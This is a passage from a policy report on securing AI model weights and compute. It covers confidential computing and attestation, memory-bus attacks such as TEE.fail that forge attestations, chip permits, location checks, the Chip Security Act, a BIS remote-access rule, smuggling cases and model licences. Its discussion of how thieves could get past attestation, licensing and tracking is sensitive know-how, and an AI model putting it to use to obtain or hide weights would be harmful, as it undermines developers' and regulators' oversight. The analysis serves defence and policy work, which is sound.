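6. If both checks succeed, the key server locks the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it. Someone who intercepts the message can't open it.
7. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, loads them into the AI chips and starts answering questions.

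Anyone who can change the key server's rules can get the weights. If the developer uses a cloud company's own key service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can approve themselves with one edit. The developer can instead run its own key server, but building one securely is hard. The developer can also put the key server inside the protected area, as RAND's top two security levels effectively require. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server disconnected until a machine needs to load the weights.

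The developer also needs to remove old versions from the list of approved programs when it finds flaws in them. Otherwise, an attacker can deliberately run a flawed version, get the key and exploit the flaw. A valid attestation proves only that a particular program is running, so it will still be valid if that program has a bug that leaks weights.

### What Nvidia's chips protect

AI chips do most of the computation when a model runs, so the protected area has to include them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 chip encrypted its traffic with the main processor but not its own memory or the fast direct links between AI chips. That was a serious limitation for frontier models, which need many chips working together.

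Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200s by running the same work with the protection on and off. Serving a model with 229 billion parameters was about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on eight. At November's price of about $76 an hour for eight B200s, a 3% loss costs a little over $2 an hour.

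With encryption on, badly configured software lost 30% to 40% of its speed. Most of that loss comes from communication, because each instruction that the main processor sends to an AI chip takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In one test, encryption made a step take 2.41 times as long when the software sent about 181 instructions separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them.

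Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only the protection's performance overhead and did not test whether it works. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer renting part of a B300 server can verify that the main processor is protected and that the AI chips are in confidential mode. But the attestation doesn't yet cover the software that manages the switches between the chips, or the routes it sets up.

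### Hosting on other people's machines

A developer that trusts this system can put its model in places where it would never send a readable file. These places include cloud companies, small data centres close to users, and customers' own buildings, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. On 21 October 2026, Nvidia launched a product for this purpose called Confidential Bare Metal. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets frontier developers run models on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses while protecting the model and the data.

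The software company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for the rules that developers attach to models tied to approved hardware. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of a company that wants an AI agent to search sensitive records without sending them to an outside server. The company can run the model itself, and the developer's key goes only to an approved serving program. The standard is at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

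Some recent products use the same technology to protect customers' data from the developer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, uses it to hide prompts and answers from the cloud company and from Cohere itself. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

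Hiding both the weights and the prompts makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic found the platform behind the chikungunya request because it could read the request and investigate the account. A developer can still put filters inside the protected area to block questions, but nobody at the company would see what the filters missed.

The same approach could work between countries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a government could run another country's model on its own machines. The government would get private access that nobody could revoke, and the developer would know that the government couldn't alter the model, spread it further or remove its safeguards.

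If the developer controlled the key server, however, it could revoke access by refusing to release the key the next time a machine restarted. A government that wanted lasting access would need the key to stay in its own protected machines, and the developer could then no longer withdraw the model. The two sides would have to agree on where the key is kept before installing anything.

### Three attacks through the memory

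In 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. In all three, the attacker places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Universities | Memory | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | DDR4 | under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
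| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR4 | up to about $1,000 | Intel's SGX protection |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR5, the newer type | under $1,000 | Intel and AMD protection, and checks on Nvidia's AI chips |

The attacker needs to open the server, so someone who breaks in over the internet can't do this alone. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A dishonest host would have both kinds of access. KU Leuven also mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as risks, and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

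Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output, so patterns survive the encryption. This weakness is a side effect of a change that let Intel raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most worrying attack for weights because it broke attestation as well as secrecy. The team extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted, and could use it to sign false statements that a program was running in a protected area. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as coming from their own, and ran work on AI chips with no protection.

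An attacker who could do this might get past the check in step 5 of the design above and receive the decryption key on a machine whose memory they could read. The researchers demonstrated the problem on applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala, and on blockchain services. They did not take a frontier model's weights, and a developer's key server may make additional checks.

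Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both put physical attacks of this type outside what the companies' products protect against. AMD planned no fix, and Intel indicated to the researchers that an update couldn't repair the memory encryption on current processors.

Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out that the chip makers had never promised protection against physical attacks. This leaves customers in an odd position, because the trust model in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) has them distrust the cloud company as the machine's administrator but trust it not to tamper with the running hardware.

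That may be reasonable with Amazon or Microsoft, which would lose a lot of business if they were caught opening servers to steal from customers. It is much less reasonable with a government that wants the model and controls the building. RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for protected areas that resist physical attacks, and these server processors don't resist them.

### A list of trusted buildings

Since the attacks, some services now check where a processor is or who manages it. Intel and AMD have their own ways of proving this. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) proposes a method that works across several makers' processors. The company running a data centre reads each processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. The key server then requires both the certificate and a normal attestation, and the two must contain the same identifier.

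An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can't use it to get anything from this key server, because the key belongs to a processor that isn't on the list. The additional check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the listed machines, and considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix. The list therefore works well against a thief posing as a respectable cloud company, but the assumption fails for a dishonest host, which has the listed machines in its own building. Developers can use confidential computing to protect weights from a cloud company's remote administrators, but they shouldn't rely on it to protect weights from the owner of the building.

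### If someone can forge the signature

Attestation also depends on digital signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. They also rescheduled their own switch to those standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than previously planned.

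Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect attestation. Anyone who could forge the manufacturer's signatures could produce a false attestation for any processor on a trusted list without opening a server. Anthropic and OpenAI can replace the cryptography in their own software, but they also depend on the chip makers for attestation.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic had already warned in 2025 about breakthroughs of this kind, and that a thief could copy the encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them. Re-encrypting the original with a better method wouldn't protect the stolen copy. This matters more when the developer uses outside hosts, because each host may already have the encrypted file. But the model may be obsolete by the time the thief can read it.

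### Chips that need a permit

Offline licensing restricts the chip instead of the model. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a simple design that a chip maker could add by updating the chip's firmware, the basic software built into it.

The permit is a small file that a regulator signs. It contains one chip's identifier, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a chip works. The chip checks the signature and identifier, and checks that the serial number is higher than on any permit it has already used. It then counts down the allowance as it works and stops at zero until the owner loads another permit.

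Petrie's example permit allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can request the permit by email. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a less strict variant, in which a chip with an expired permit could keep running at a reduced speed.

The chip has to record which permits it has used, or its owner could reuse the same one forever. Petrie suggests recording this in fuses that the chip can burn but not restore, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one fuse per permit, a chip meant to last five years needs permits that each last about 18 days. Shorter permits would let a regulator stop a chip sooner but would use up the fuses faster.

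Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a chip maker could develop a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Petrie thought that, at best, the mechanism could be deployed within 12 months, including on chips already sold, and a more secure hardware version could follow in two to four years. Petrie acknowledged that these were rough guesses because chip makers publish little about their designs. About 11 months later, in March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* still recommended implementing periodic authorisation.

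Owners of existing chips have no reason to install an update that lets someone else switch the chips off, unless the law or a warranty requires it. A single faulty firmware release could let its users avoid the permits indefinitely by never updating again. And anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue permits for every chip.

### A sealed box with its own processor

In a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip, or a group of them, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that handles all data entering and leaving. This guarantee processor could enforce rules and prove facts about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the details. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device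 would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

The proposal combines the two kinds of control. The guarantee processor could encrypt a model's weights before they left the box, so that only other approved boxes could decrypt them. The chip's memory would also be inside the enclosure, where an attacker using a circuit board like those in the 2025 attacks couldn't reach it.

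Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible. They say the necessary physical security and verification methods could take several years to develop, and early versions might have to compromise on both security and the complexity of the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers cheaper starting points, including firmware changes and equipment added to existing chips.

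Even a perfect enclosure couldn't detect every misuse. If a user asks a model to find security flaws in a program, the chip can't determine whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

### Who holds the switch?

A regulator that can withhold permits from a terrorist group can also withhold them from a political opponent or an ally whose votes it dislikes. Petrie wanted to keep chip makers out of licensing decisions because they have commercial interests, and suggested that several regulators might have to sign each permit. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling chips would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule.

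That would make it hard for one government to take over the system, but a dispute between the states could shut down everybody's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install a signed update every three months or stop working. If the states refused to sign the next update, even companies that had followed all the rules could lose the use of their chips. The states could agree on longer intervals, but a newly discovered flaw would then go unpatched for longer.

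A verification-only system would avoid much of this. The chip would provide proof of how its owner had used it but would never block any use. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no coercive power they don't already have. But it would not stop a country that was willing to be caught.

Foreign buyers have a further reason to worry, because a mechanism that lets one government disable a chip looks much like a back door to another government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design, letting rival states take sample chips apart, and building the self-destruct mechanism so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Publication and inspection would expose a flaw in the shared design or a large batch of altered chips, but would be less likely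 to expose a handful of chips that a spy agency had altered for one customer.

States would also need a reason to stay in the agreement. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, they have one if leaving gives a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. At those limits, if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, leaving is worth about as much as staying (0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01). But each government would act on its own estimates, and one that saw only a 2% chance of catastrophe, or thought winning was worth three times as much as a balance of power, would leave.

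### If the thief has the decrypted weights

Decrypted weights are identical to the originals, so a thief who has them can load them onto any server with enough memory, without using the developer's key server. An open-weight release lets anyone do the same. Confidential computing also doesn't prevent distillation.

A thief may not have to break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that developers normally finish training a model before encrypting it for this kind of system, so a readable copy exists first. The developer can destroy that copy or, for its most dangerous models, train inside protected areas as well, so that even its own staff never hold readable weights.

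Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% for training on a single eight-chip server. On the $1.3 billion run from the earlier calculation, that would add roughly $130 million to $170 million. The added cost could be higher, because they didn't measure traffic between servers and a run that size uses thousands of servers. Researchers would also find it much harder to examine a model whose weights they couldn't read.

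Licensed chips offer some protection after a model's weights are stolen, but much less than they offer against unauthorised training. Petrie's permit counts clock cycles regardless of which model is running, so a thief with licensed chips could run the stolen weights on them. Even if a regulator refused the thief permits, the thief could rent licensed chips under another name or use older chips that need no permit.

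Petrie argues for the firmware version partly because someone might defeat the protection on one chip with expensive equipment and careful work, but would struggle to repeat it on thousands. That is a good argument for preventing a training run that takes 21,000 chips, but running a copy of a model takes only eight chips. If the world had 10 million powerful AI chips and the licensing system missed 1% of them, the remaining 100,000 could run 12,500 copies of a stolen model.

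A stricter rule could require every chip to block any model without an approved signature. Chips would have to detect a stolen model even if the thief had altered the weights or disguised the calculation. The rule would also block honest people who train or modify their own models. Petrie and colleagues expect that determined groups will always find some chips outside the system. They are more hopeful about models that developers train inside sealed boxes and never let out in readable form, since a thief would have no decrypted file to take.

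## Tracking chips and the people who use them

A government that can't switch chips off can still try to track them. Compute provenance is a verifiable record of which chips trained or ran a model, where, and for whom. Usually no single party has all of this information. The owner of the building knows where the chip is, the cloud company knows who pays the bill, and often only the customer knows which model is on the chip. Unlike a chip that needs a permit to run, a tracked chip keeps working for whoever has it, so tracking helps only if somebody acts on the record.

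### A limit on the number of copies

Every running copy of a model occupies some chips, so

copies running at once ≤ chips available ÷ chips per copy

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculations needs eight B200s at 8 bits per weight, so 100,000 chips can run at most 12,500 copies. At 4 bits it fits on four chips, so the maximum rises to 25,000. A single copy can serve many users at once, so the number of chips limits useful work less tightly than it limits copies.

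A regulator can lower the maximum number of copies people can run by restricting their access to chips, whether the weights were stolen or published. Lowering it to zero is hopeless, because if the world had 10 million suitable chips, a tracking system would have to account for all but seven of them, or 99.99993%, to rule out even one hidden copy.

### Timing a signal

A chip could report its position by GPS, but its owner could feed it false signals. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposed using the delay in a chip's replies instead:

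1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of delay. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of the server, which rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km.

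A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip in Hong Kong can't pass for one in Singapore. Another computer in Singapore couldn't answer quickly on the chip's behalf, because it would have to forward the random number to the chip for signing. That computer could sign the number itself if the smuggler had extracted the chip's key, as TEE.fail did with an Intel server processor, so AI chips would need to protect their keys better than that processor did.

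A slow reply proves little, since the chip may be far away or its network may be busy. If signing the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip's maximum possible distance from the server grows by 750 km. That hardly matters in Singapore, but Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a nearby server in under a millisecond to show that it isn't in China.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data-centre operators. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An honest operator might install it to reassure a regulator, but a smuggler wouldn't.

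### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of location check for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Options for the check include inspections, company declarations, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an *MIT Technology Review* report.

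The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. The physics and Nvidia's own software both suggest that Foster is right about feasibility, although a system that cooperative customers choose to install is easier to build than one that smugglers can't defeat. The bill's supporters have commercial interests too. According to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), three companies that wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the bill develop location technology.

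Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, raises other objections to the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, and it could choose "periodic" inspections instead of signals. Rehman points out that unless inspections are random or at very short notice, the owner can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

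Even random inspections would mainly catch large diversions. Suppose a company has bought 100,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them. An inspector who asks to see 44 chips, picked at random from the sales records, has a 99% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the company has moved only eight, an inspector who asks to see 1,000 has just an 8% chance. Every chip could instead send a signal, but chips also stop signaling when they break down or go offline for repair. If 1% of the company's chips were silent for those reasons, the eight missing chips would be hard to distinguish from about a thousand others.

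Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers are considering adding to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, for the first time backed a set of tighter restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

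### Chips that went missing

Smugglers have moved enough chips to matter for training as well as for running copies. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology. At Exxact's price, that sum would buy about 7,500 servers with eight B200s each. A Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prosecutors there have charged four people and four companies in a case about servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

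The investigation with the widest consequences concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary for Nvidia chips and found empty server racks. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) suggests that the hardware was never installed. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether another subsidiary re-exported its chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*).

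ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American agents went to Singapore to inspect the company. In November 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia were still trying to find some of the chips. A working location system should have found, within a day, any that were switched on. This is the best argument for the Chip Security Act. But investigators haven't proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and empty racks alone can't show where the chips went.

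### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies can use restricted chips more easily by renting them where they are. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Megaspeed also openly served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Location checks don't detect this, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would be.

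For years the government had told companies that this was also legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, concluded in January 2009 that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company needed a licence to ship a chip to Beijing but could rent the same chip in Malaysia to a customer in Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

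On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to change this. The Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled technology over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advises cloud companies to prepare for requirements to check their customers more thoroughly and document individual transactions.

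### What a cloud company can see

Banks use the term "know your customer" for this kind of check. A cloud company asks for the customer's legal name, finds out who ultimately owns the customer, and compares both with the payment details and the network addresses the customer logs in from. It may also ask how the customer plans to use the chips. The resellers who sell access to Claude under false identities show the limits of these checks. A front company with real documents and a working bank account is harder to detect than a stolen credit card.

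The company also knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, how much electricity they draw, and how much data moves between them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use such information to recognise large training runs without reading customers' data. In these runs, thousands of chips work on one job for weeks and exchange data in regular bursts. Chips that serve users handle many small, separate requests and are usually busier during the day.

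None of this shows which model a customer is running. A server running a stolen model uses about as much power, and sends about as much data, as one running an open-weight model of the same size and design. To tell them apart, the cloud company would have to read the weights in the customer's memory and compare them with a fingerprint from the developer. Most customers would object to that, and confidential computing is meant to make it impossible. Developers can use confidential computing to protect their weights on someone else's server, but a thief can also use it to hide stolen weights from the cloud company.

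### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) before Congress had finished with the bill. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to describe ordinary AI chips and models. According to a footnote, an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The rule therefore isn't limited to more capable future systems.

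Its main provision requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or pass them on abroad, if the exporter or reseller knows they will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS will decide applications case by case.

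The duty continues after the sale, so if a data centre starts serving these customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters all have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries.

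Commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt because BIS doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping or social media company can therefore keep renting large numbers of chips abroad for this purpose. The same chips can train a language model, so the data centre has to know how its customer uses them, which is the hardest part of the record to get.

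A second provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier files reports. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights.

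### How much is "significant"?

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the size in bits of the numbers it works on. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 36,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 333 B200s, or 42 eight-chip servers.

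In nine months, 333 B200s would complete less than 2% of a training run the size of Grok 4's. A company can't get around the threshold by renting 300 chips in each of 70 data centres and connecting them, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to work as a unified whole. The threshold is low enough to interfere with frontier training if data centres obey the rule.

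BIS also wants to stop these companies from *running* advanced models on rented chips, but the threshold is far too high for that. A data centre could rent 41 servers to a Chinese company without a licence, as long as it rented nothing to any other listed customer. The company could run 41 copies of a trillion-parameter model on them. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for a commercial Kimi K3 service, which is less than a fifth of the threshold.

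Distillation also fits under it. Training a model of Kimi K3's size on the answers from the February campaigns would take 333 B200s about 25 hours, while pretraining the model would take them nearly two years.

### Objections to the rule

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, praised BIS for closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. Lawyers and reporters have been less impressed by how BIS closed it.

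Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five countries, and didn't establish how much new licence requirements would achieve compared with better enforcement of the old ones. The Megaspeed investigation partly explains the choice of Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, but not Brazil. The point about enforcement is stronger. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal, and BIS took until May 2025 to request Nvidia's records in an investigation it had opened in 2024. The new requirements add to its workload, since it must now review licence applications for five more countries.

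Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to be annoyed if the government now treats their old contracts as suspect. The House also passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been less necessary if BIS clearly had that power already. The rule partly avoids the question of whether it does by attaching the licence to the chips instead of the rental. That approach is less convincing for chips already installed abroad when the rule took effect.

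The rule's authorship is also odd. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. A week earlier, the Treasury secretary had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Other departments can write a good rule, but BIS has to enforce it.

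*AI Export Controls*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, warns that restricting remote access would probably also limit innovation in the United States. It discusses proposed legislation, but data centres that lose Chinese customers because of the rule will presumably buy fewer American chips. How many fewer depends on how many licences BIS grants.

### Proving how someone made a model

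Researchers have looked for ways to check what chips have done without relying on the customer's word. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. An inspector would later read the snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the owner to show which training run they came from.

To answer, the owner needs evidence that a particular set of data and a particular amount of computation produced those weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe one method:

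1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data the model saw, in what order, and with which settings.
2. The developer commits to this record, so that it can't change the record later without the inspector noticing.
3. The inspector picks some of the intervals, starts from the saved weights, repeats the training on the recorded data, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved weights.
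4. The inspector also tests whether the model predicts the recorded data unusually well just after supposedly seeing it, as a model normally does with recent training data.

Repeating 1% of a $1.3 billion training run would cost about $13 million, which a government could afford. But the repeated weights never match the originals exactly, because of the same rounding differences that complicate inference verification. The inspector has to accept small discrepancies, which a developer could exploit to cheat. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that people could forge an earlier kind of training record with so little computation that the record was unreliable. Choi and colleagues' method caught all the attacks known at the time, but they tested it on small language models, and a developer could still conceal a small amount of data.

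The inspector also needs to see the weights and the data, which creates another copy for somebody to steal. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by showing the inspector that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues built one for model training. For an image model with 10 million parameters, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. Kimi K3 has 280,000 times as many parameters, and a large training run has many thousands of steps, so these proofs are not yet close to practical for frontier models.

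If such records did become practical, a cloud company could ask for one before running any large model. A thief who had taken only the finished weights wouldn't have the earlier ones or the training data. Neither would most people who had legitimately downloaded an open-weight model, so the company would need a list of permitted public models. (Other tests compare two sets of weights directly to see whether one derives from the other, and need no training record.)

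### A thief who needs one server

The table compares the quantities above, assuming that every chip is a B200 and every server has eight. The last column gives the number of chips as a share of the 21,000 needed to complete a run of Grok 4's size in nine months.

| Quantity | Chips | Copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rented server | 8 | 1 | 0.04% |
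| Just under the November threshold | 328 | 41 | 1.6% |
| The 917 smuggled servers | 7,336 | 917 | 35% |
| Servers worth $2.5 billion | about 60,000 | about 7,500 | 280% |

Someone who has stolen a model's weights can rent the single server needed to run it under a false name. The server passes the location check because it hasn't moved. The November rule doesn't apply to so few chips, and the cloud company sees a small customer running a large model, like thousands of others. If 125,000 such servers were for rent and a screening program wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have to look into 1,250 innocent customers to find one thief, and the program might not flag the thief at all.

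A thief in China may be able to buy chips instead of renting them. US policy allows sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China under licence, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Eight H200s have about 1,128 GB of memory in total, slightly more than is needed to load the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits.

Tracking is a much bigger problem for a thief who wants to run the model on a large scale. Running 10,000 copies takes 80,000 chips, which would cost about $6.7 billion a year to rent at November's prices. A few stolen credit cards would not cover that rent, and a smuggler would have to hide from inspectors that 10,000 servers were missing.

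## Licences, copyright and trade secrets

If a thief runs a stolen model on one rented server and no tracking system detects it, the developer's only recourse may be legal action. The same is true of a developer that has published its weights and objects to how someone uses them.

A model licence is a developer's permission to use its model on certain conditions. A government licence is a state's permission to do something otherwise banned, such as exporting advanced chips. A company can need both. Moonshot lets anyone run its Kimi K2.5 model, but a supplier may still need a US licence to ship the chips for it to Malaysia. Exporting chips without a government licence can lead to prosecution, while breaking a model licence usually leads at worst to a lawsuit, and the developer needs a legal basis to sue.

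### What developers allow

| Terms | Who can get the weights | Conditions for large companies | Barred uses | Training other models on the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT licence (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-R1) | Anyone | None | None | Allowed |
| Modified MIT licence (Kimi K2.5) | Anyone | Display the model's name | None | Allowed |
| Meta's Llama 3 licence | Anyone who accepts the terms | Ask Meta for a separate licence | Weapons, crime and others | Only to improve Llama models |
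| OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | Anyone | None | Medical advice, predicting crimes and others | Allowed, if the new model keeps the same bans |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service | Nobody | None of this kind | A long list | Barred for rival models |

The MIT licence, a decades-old software licence, lets people copy, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai chose it for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Moonshot added one condition for K2.5, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently.

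Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affects only a handful of them. Meta counts the users in the month before it releases the model, so a start-up that passes 700 million a year later doesn't need to ask. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has let people use the models' outputs to train other models if the new model's name starts with "Llama".

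OpenRAIL-M is a responsible-use licence, which allows almost everything except a list of harmful uses. It also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the developer can't do this once someone has downloaded the file.

### Does anyone own the weights?

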